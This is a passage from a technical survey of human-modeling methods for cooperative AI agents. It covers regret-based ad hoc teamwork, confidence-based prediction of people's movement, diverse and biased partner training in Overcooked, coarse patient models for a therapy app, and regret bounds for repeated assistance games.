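A designer can plan for every partner who is plausible given the data. In the earlier choice among three actions, S earned 10 points if the partner went left and nothing otherwise, while the safe action always earned 6. If the chance that the partner goes left could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, S guarantees an average of 5.5, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case payoff plays safe. With more data, the designer might narrow the range to between 0.62 and 0.78. S then guarantees an average of 6.2, more than the safe action, so the agent can act on the model.

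An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret (its shortfall from the best action) would choose S with either range. It would still choose S if the chance of left could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, even though S might then earn only 4.

Planning around regret also helps when some partners are hopeless, like the cook in Forced Coordination who refuses to move. Every strategy does equally well with this cook, so the agent's regret is always zero. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret can therefore ignore this cook and prepare for other partners.

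*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) tested both rules with a pool of simulated partners. During training, an adversary kept shifting the mix toward the partners with whom the agent earned the least or, in the other version, had the most regret.

One test was three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a common-payoff game. In each round, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The payoff-based agent learned mostly to defect, because its worst partner always defects. This guaranteed it 3 points over the three rounds, but its largest regret was 9, which is the difference between the 12 points two copies of an agent would each get by always cooperating and the 3 they would each get by always defecting. With new partners similar to those in training, the regret-based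 agent's worst payoff was 2.78 and its largest regret was 4.35.

The other test used two kitchens from a version of Overcooked. The table shows results with partners the agents had not trained with.

| Training partners | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix shifts toward lowest payoff | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Mix shifts toward largest regret | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Equal mix throughout | 151 | 34 | 327 |
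| Self-play | 117 | 7 | 368 |

Both adversarial mixes did better than the equal mix, but the difference in regret between the two adversarial mixes is within the margin of error. Caution may not be the only reason they did well. The agent trained on the equal mix was supposed to maximize its average score with the training partners, yet it averaged 210 with them, while the payoff-based agent averaged 267. The shifting mix therefore seems to have made learning easier too.

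Villin and colleagues also prove that an agent's worst-case payoff can't fall far if each new partner resembles one in the training pool. If ε limits the difference in their action probabilities, *T* is the number of steps and *r* is the largest reward per step, the fall is less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T^2\,r}{2}$$

The limit grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. In the prisoner's dilemma test, ε was 0.5, so the limit was 11.25 points. The payoff-based agent could have lost only 3 guaranteed points, and it lost none.

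Planning for a set of partners keeps the benefit of modeling when the set is narrow and includes someone like the real partner, whereas a restricted Nash response allows for any opponent. The regret rule requires a best response to each partner in the set, or an estimate of one, which takes a lot of computation. *ROTATE* (2025) uses regret to find new training partners instead of using a fixed pool, but it argues for good results only with competent teammates, which leaves out people who play badly.

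### Doubting the model during the interaction

An agent can also check its model against what the person does. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave the β of the Boltzmann formula a new interpretation. Instead of measuring how reliably a person chooses, it measures how well the robot's model explains them. After each action *a* in situation *s*, the robot updates its belief *b* about β by Bayes' rule:

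$$b'(\beta)\propto P(a\mid s;\beta)\,b(\beta)$$

Suppose a drone expects someone to walk straight to a door, and turning aside is worth 1 less to them under its model. It considers β = 5 and β = 0 equally likely. At β = 5 the person goes straight 99.3% of the time, and at β = 0 half the time. After a single turn aside, the probability of β = 5 falls from 50% to 1.3%. The drone now gives the next step straight ahead a probability of 51% instead of 75%, so it leaves more room. It would take seven straight steps to make β = 5 the likelier value again. (The full method lets old observations fade, so it recovers faster.)

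Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying through the same space. One version of the drone updated its confidence, β, and two others kept β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people went around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the version that updated its confidence usually kept farther from them and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, that version arrived several seconds sooner than the others while keeping a similar distance from people. The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, so these results don't show how it would do with people who try to avoid it.

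The robot still acts on the wrong model until it notices the problem. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculates how long this can take and notes that a robot with less certain predictions must stay farther from people. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a system that starts from a high and a low level of confidence. It is designed to avoid jumping between them, because a jump could abruptly change the range of movements it guards against.

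*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to learning what people want. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a person, and she pushes the arm away. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push happens to lower the cup. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup nearer the table, so the robot keeps it low from then on.

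Bobu and colleagues had the robot compare her push, *u*, with the gentlest push, *u*\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of β is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where *k* is the number of joints she can act on, here 7. If the gentlest push has a squared size of 1, a nearly direct push with a squared size of 1.1 gives an estimate of 35. A mostly sideways push with a squared size of 8 gives 0.5, which suggests that she was trying to change something else.

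The robot then revises its weights θ, which set how costly it considers each feature, by

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,w\left[\Phi(\text{corrected path})-\Phi(\text{original path})\right]$$

Here Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the change. The factor *w* is the probability that the push concerned a feature the robot knows, given the estimate of β and the change the push caused. An ordinary learner sets *w* to 1. When *w* is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

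Twelve people corrected a real robot arm in four tasks with each kind of learner. In two tasks, the robot lacked the feature they wanted to correct. The cautious learner then followed a path significantly closer to the desired one (p = .001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the right feature, the learners did not differ significantly, though a study of 12 people could miss a small loss from using the cautious learner.

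The robot therefore benefits only from corrections it can explain. It never learns to stay away from the person, so she has to keep pushing it. This method also can't detect a wrong model that explains behavior well. For example, the myopic walker seemed perfectly rational to a learner that allowed for equal near and distant rewards, so the learner would have had no reason to lower β.

### Practicing with many kinds of partner

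An agent that trains with a single model fitted to human data may come to rely on that model's quirks. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains the agent with a varied population of partners instead. The designer trains many self-play agents separately, saves earlier, less skilled versions of each, and then trains a final agent with all the finished agents and saved versions. This needs no human data, and the final agent can learn to adapt during a game.

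But every partner in the population has learned to maximize the game's score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show the problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so all the training partners learned to make only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the final agent added onions and made it worthless.

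Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives some of the training partners private rewards for events such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot. These rewards are weighted randomly, so one partner may prefer tomatoes and another may keep putting dishes on the counters. Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept 36 partners. Half had private rewards, and half had learned to maximize the game's score under a method that encourages variety.

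They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This is weaker than it sounds, because a reward of zero for everything makes every way of playing equally good. Experiments are needed to test whether random rewards produce habits like people's. The table gives average scores, and the first three rows use the behavior clones from the original Overcooked study.

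| Partner and kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Varied self-play partners | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, Asymmetric Advantages | 243 | 248 | 259 |
| Clone, Coordination Ring | 161 | 163 | 160 |
| Clone, Counter Circuit | 94 | 110 | 107 |
| Scripted tomato cook, Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 278 |
| People who preferred onions, Distant Tomato | 344 | 325 | 340 |
| People, Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 383 |

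The biased partners made little difference with the clones, which Yu and colleagues say capture only a narrow range of human play, but an enormous difference with a scripted cook who only adds tomatoes. The researchers wrote this script to represent a strong preference, so the result shows how badly the other agents can fail but not how often they would.

The results with people come from 60 volunteers divided among five kitchens. In Distant Tomato, only the agent trained with biased partners ever added a tomato correctly to a partly filled pot, averaging 1.41 times a game. It did about as well as the other agents when the people preferred onions, as those agents expected. In the three onion-only kitchens, it scored significantly higher than the other agents in Counter Circuit and about the same as them in the other two.

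This method requires a designer to list the events that people might care about. A list of ingredients and dishes, for example, leaves out habits such as always going around the kitchen clockwise. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each partner needs its own training run and training the final agent became unstable when it learned from too few games at a time.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. The researchers trained a population of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens, then trained a final agent to play with this population in more such kitchens. The final agent also had to predict the next state of the game. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent had to learn a partner model, though nobody specified the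 model's form.

The agent had not trained in any of the five standard Overcooked kitchens, while most of the other agents had. It still had the highest average score when playing with clones of human players. In another test, 73 people each played a 200-step game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The agent again scored significantly higher than all the others, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

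Greater variety among its partners can't explain this lead. On a measure of how much partners' choices differ, its population scored 0.299, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for the most varied rival. The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed. A rival that trained in varied kitchens with only copies of itself did worse with people, but it also lacked the prediction task, so the human test doesn't separate the two effects.

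The agent seems to keep some of the benefit of modeling by working out during the game what kind of partner it has. Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill from the agent's internal state more accurately as the game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot needs two more, and another pot needs only one. The agent usually uses the nearest pot and leaves the last onion to its partner if the partner is skilled, but with an unskilled partner it more often completes the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

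An agent trained this way may still do worse than one with an accurate model if its partner has habits that were rare in training. Neither human study included an agent trained with a clone, so these results don't show that a varied population is better than a model fitted to good human data.

### Models that are coarse on purpose

A designer with little data can use a model with few enough parameters for the agent to fit quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) considers an app that encourages people to keep up their physical therapy. Its model of the patient, called a chainworld, reduces the patient's situation to a position on a line between quitting and recovery. At each step the patient exercises or doesn't. The model assumes that patients plan optimally but may care too little about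 the future, or find exercise too unpleasant, to reach their goal. Its 11 parameters include how much the app's messages change these tendencies.

The best plan for the app is always to do nothing while patients are too far from recovery for a message to help, send messages when they would change what patients do, and stop once patients would continue on their own. Suppose a patient on a ten-step line would exercise unaided from step 7 and with encouragement from step 4. If sending messages has little downside, the app should send them at steps 4, 5 and 6. A more realistic model might add pain, mood and muscle strength, but if it has the same two thresholds, it leads to the same plan. Nofshin and colleagues prove that several richer models are equivalent to a chainworld in this sense, including one in which patients become less likely to quit as they near recovery.

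They also simulated patients who broke the model's assumptions. The table shows some of the app's average rewards in its sixth episode with a patient, compared with the best of five alternatives. Values closer to zero are better.

| What the model got wrong | Chainworld, small error | Best alternative | Chainworld, large error | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that exercise leads to progress varies | −5.8 | −15.2 | −19.4 | −17.9 |
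| Patient's choices are partly random | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Unpleasantness of exercise varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Distance to quitting | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to recovery | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

With small errors, the chainworld beat the alternatives in 9 of 12 tests. With large errors, its advantage often disappeared, but it was clearly worse than the best alternative in only one test, where its estimate of patients' distance from recovery was wrong. The app's plan depends directly on that distance, so a wrong estimate makes the app send messages at the wrong stage. When the unpleasantness of exercise varied, every method did badly, even one that was given the best plan.

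A coarse model keeps the benefit of modeling when it captures what the plan depends on and the agent has to act before it can learn much. Its advantage came partly from speed, since one of the alternatives needed hundreds of episodes to do better than random choices. Nofshin and colleagues broke only one assumption at a time and assumed that designers already know how to place a patient on the line. They tested only simulated patients and left out those who could not have recovered even with the best plan.

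### Learning a joint plan over many rounds

If a person and an assistant work together many times, the assistant may not need a model of the person. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, proved a guarantee of this kind. It covers an assistance game repeated over *T* rounds, each with its own preference θ and a reward between 0 and 1. Their measure of failure, assistance regret, is

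$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and the second is what the two players earned. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average reward therefore eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

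The limit of 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a joint plan. Suppose a person has three buttons and an assistant offers 20 services, each of which satisfies some of the person's wishes. The two must choose the three services that together satisfy the most wishes. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best result in every such game.

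This share can be less than a cautious default earns. If the best joint plan is worth 8 points and the default 6, as in the modified game tree, 63% of the best is only 5.1 points. Learning can also be very slow. With ten actions for each player, the main term of the bound is 100*T*^(3/4), even ignoring its logarithm and hidden constant, so the bound guarantees nothing until after 100 million rounds. A faster version, with regret that grows roughly as √*T*, requires the players to agree beforehand on a code the human can use to tell the assistant which policy to follow.

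The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action and needs to know only its own options and the reward after each round. In the method behind the guarantee, the human has the much harder job of using all past preferences to compute a good joint plan, following their own half of it and seldom changing it. The total regret is then at most the plan's regret plus what the assistant loses each time it adapts to a change. So Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid a fitted model by assuming that the human is a kind of coordinating expert. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who acts out of habit or keeps changing how they signal.

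The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so preferences can change from round to round but not in response to what the players do. Suppose an adversary chooses each preference after seeing how the players have behaved, and the assistant earns 1 point for naming it correctly. With *N* preferences and *N* − 1 signals, a fixed code can cover all but one preference. The rarest preference comes up in at most 1/*N* of the rounds, so the best code in hindsight earns at least (*N* − 1)/*N* points per round on average. But the players choose their policies independently in each round, and the adversary can always find a preference that they will get right at most half the time.

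With ten preferences, the best code would have earned at least 0.9 a round, while the players average at most 0.5. The weaker guarantee also fails, however long they play, because 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57, which is more than 0.5. People's wishes change in response to what an assistant does, but seldom in the way that would be worst for it, so an assistant might still do well without any such guarantee.
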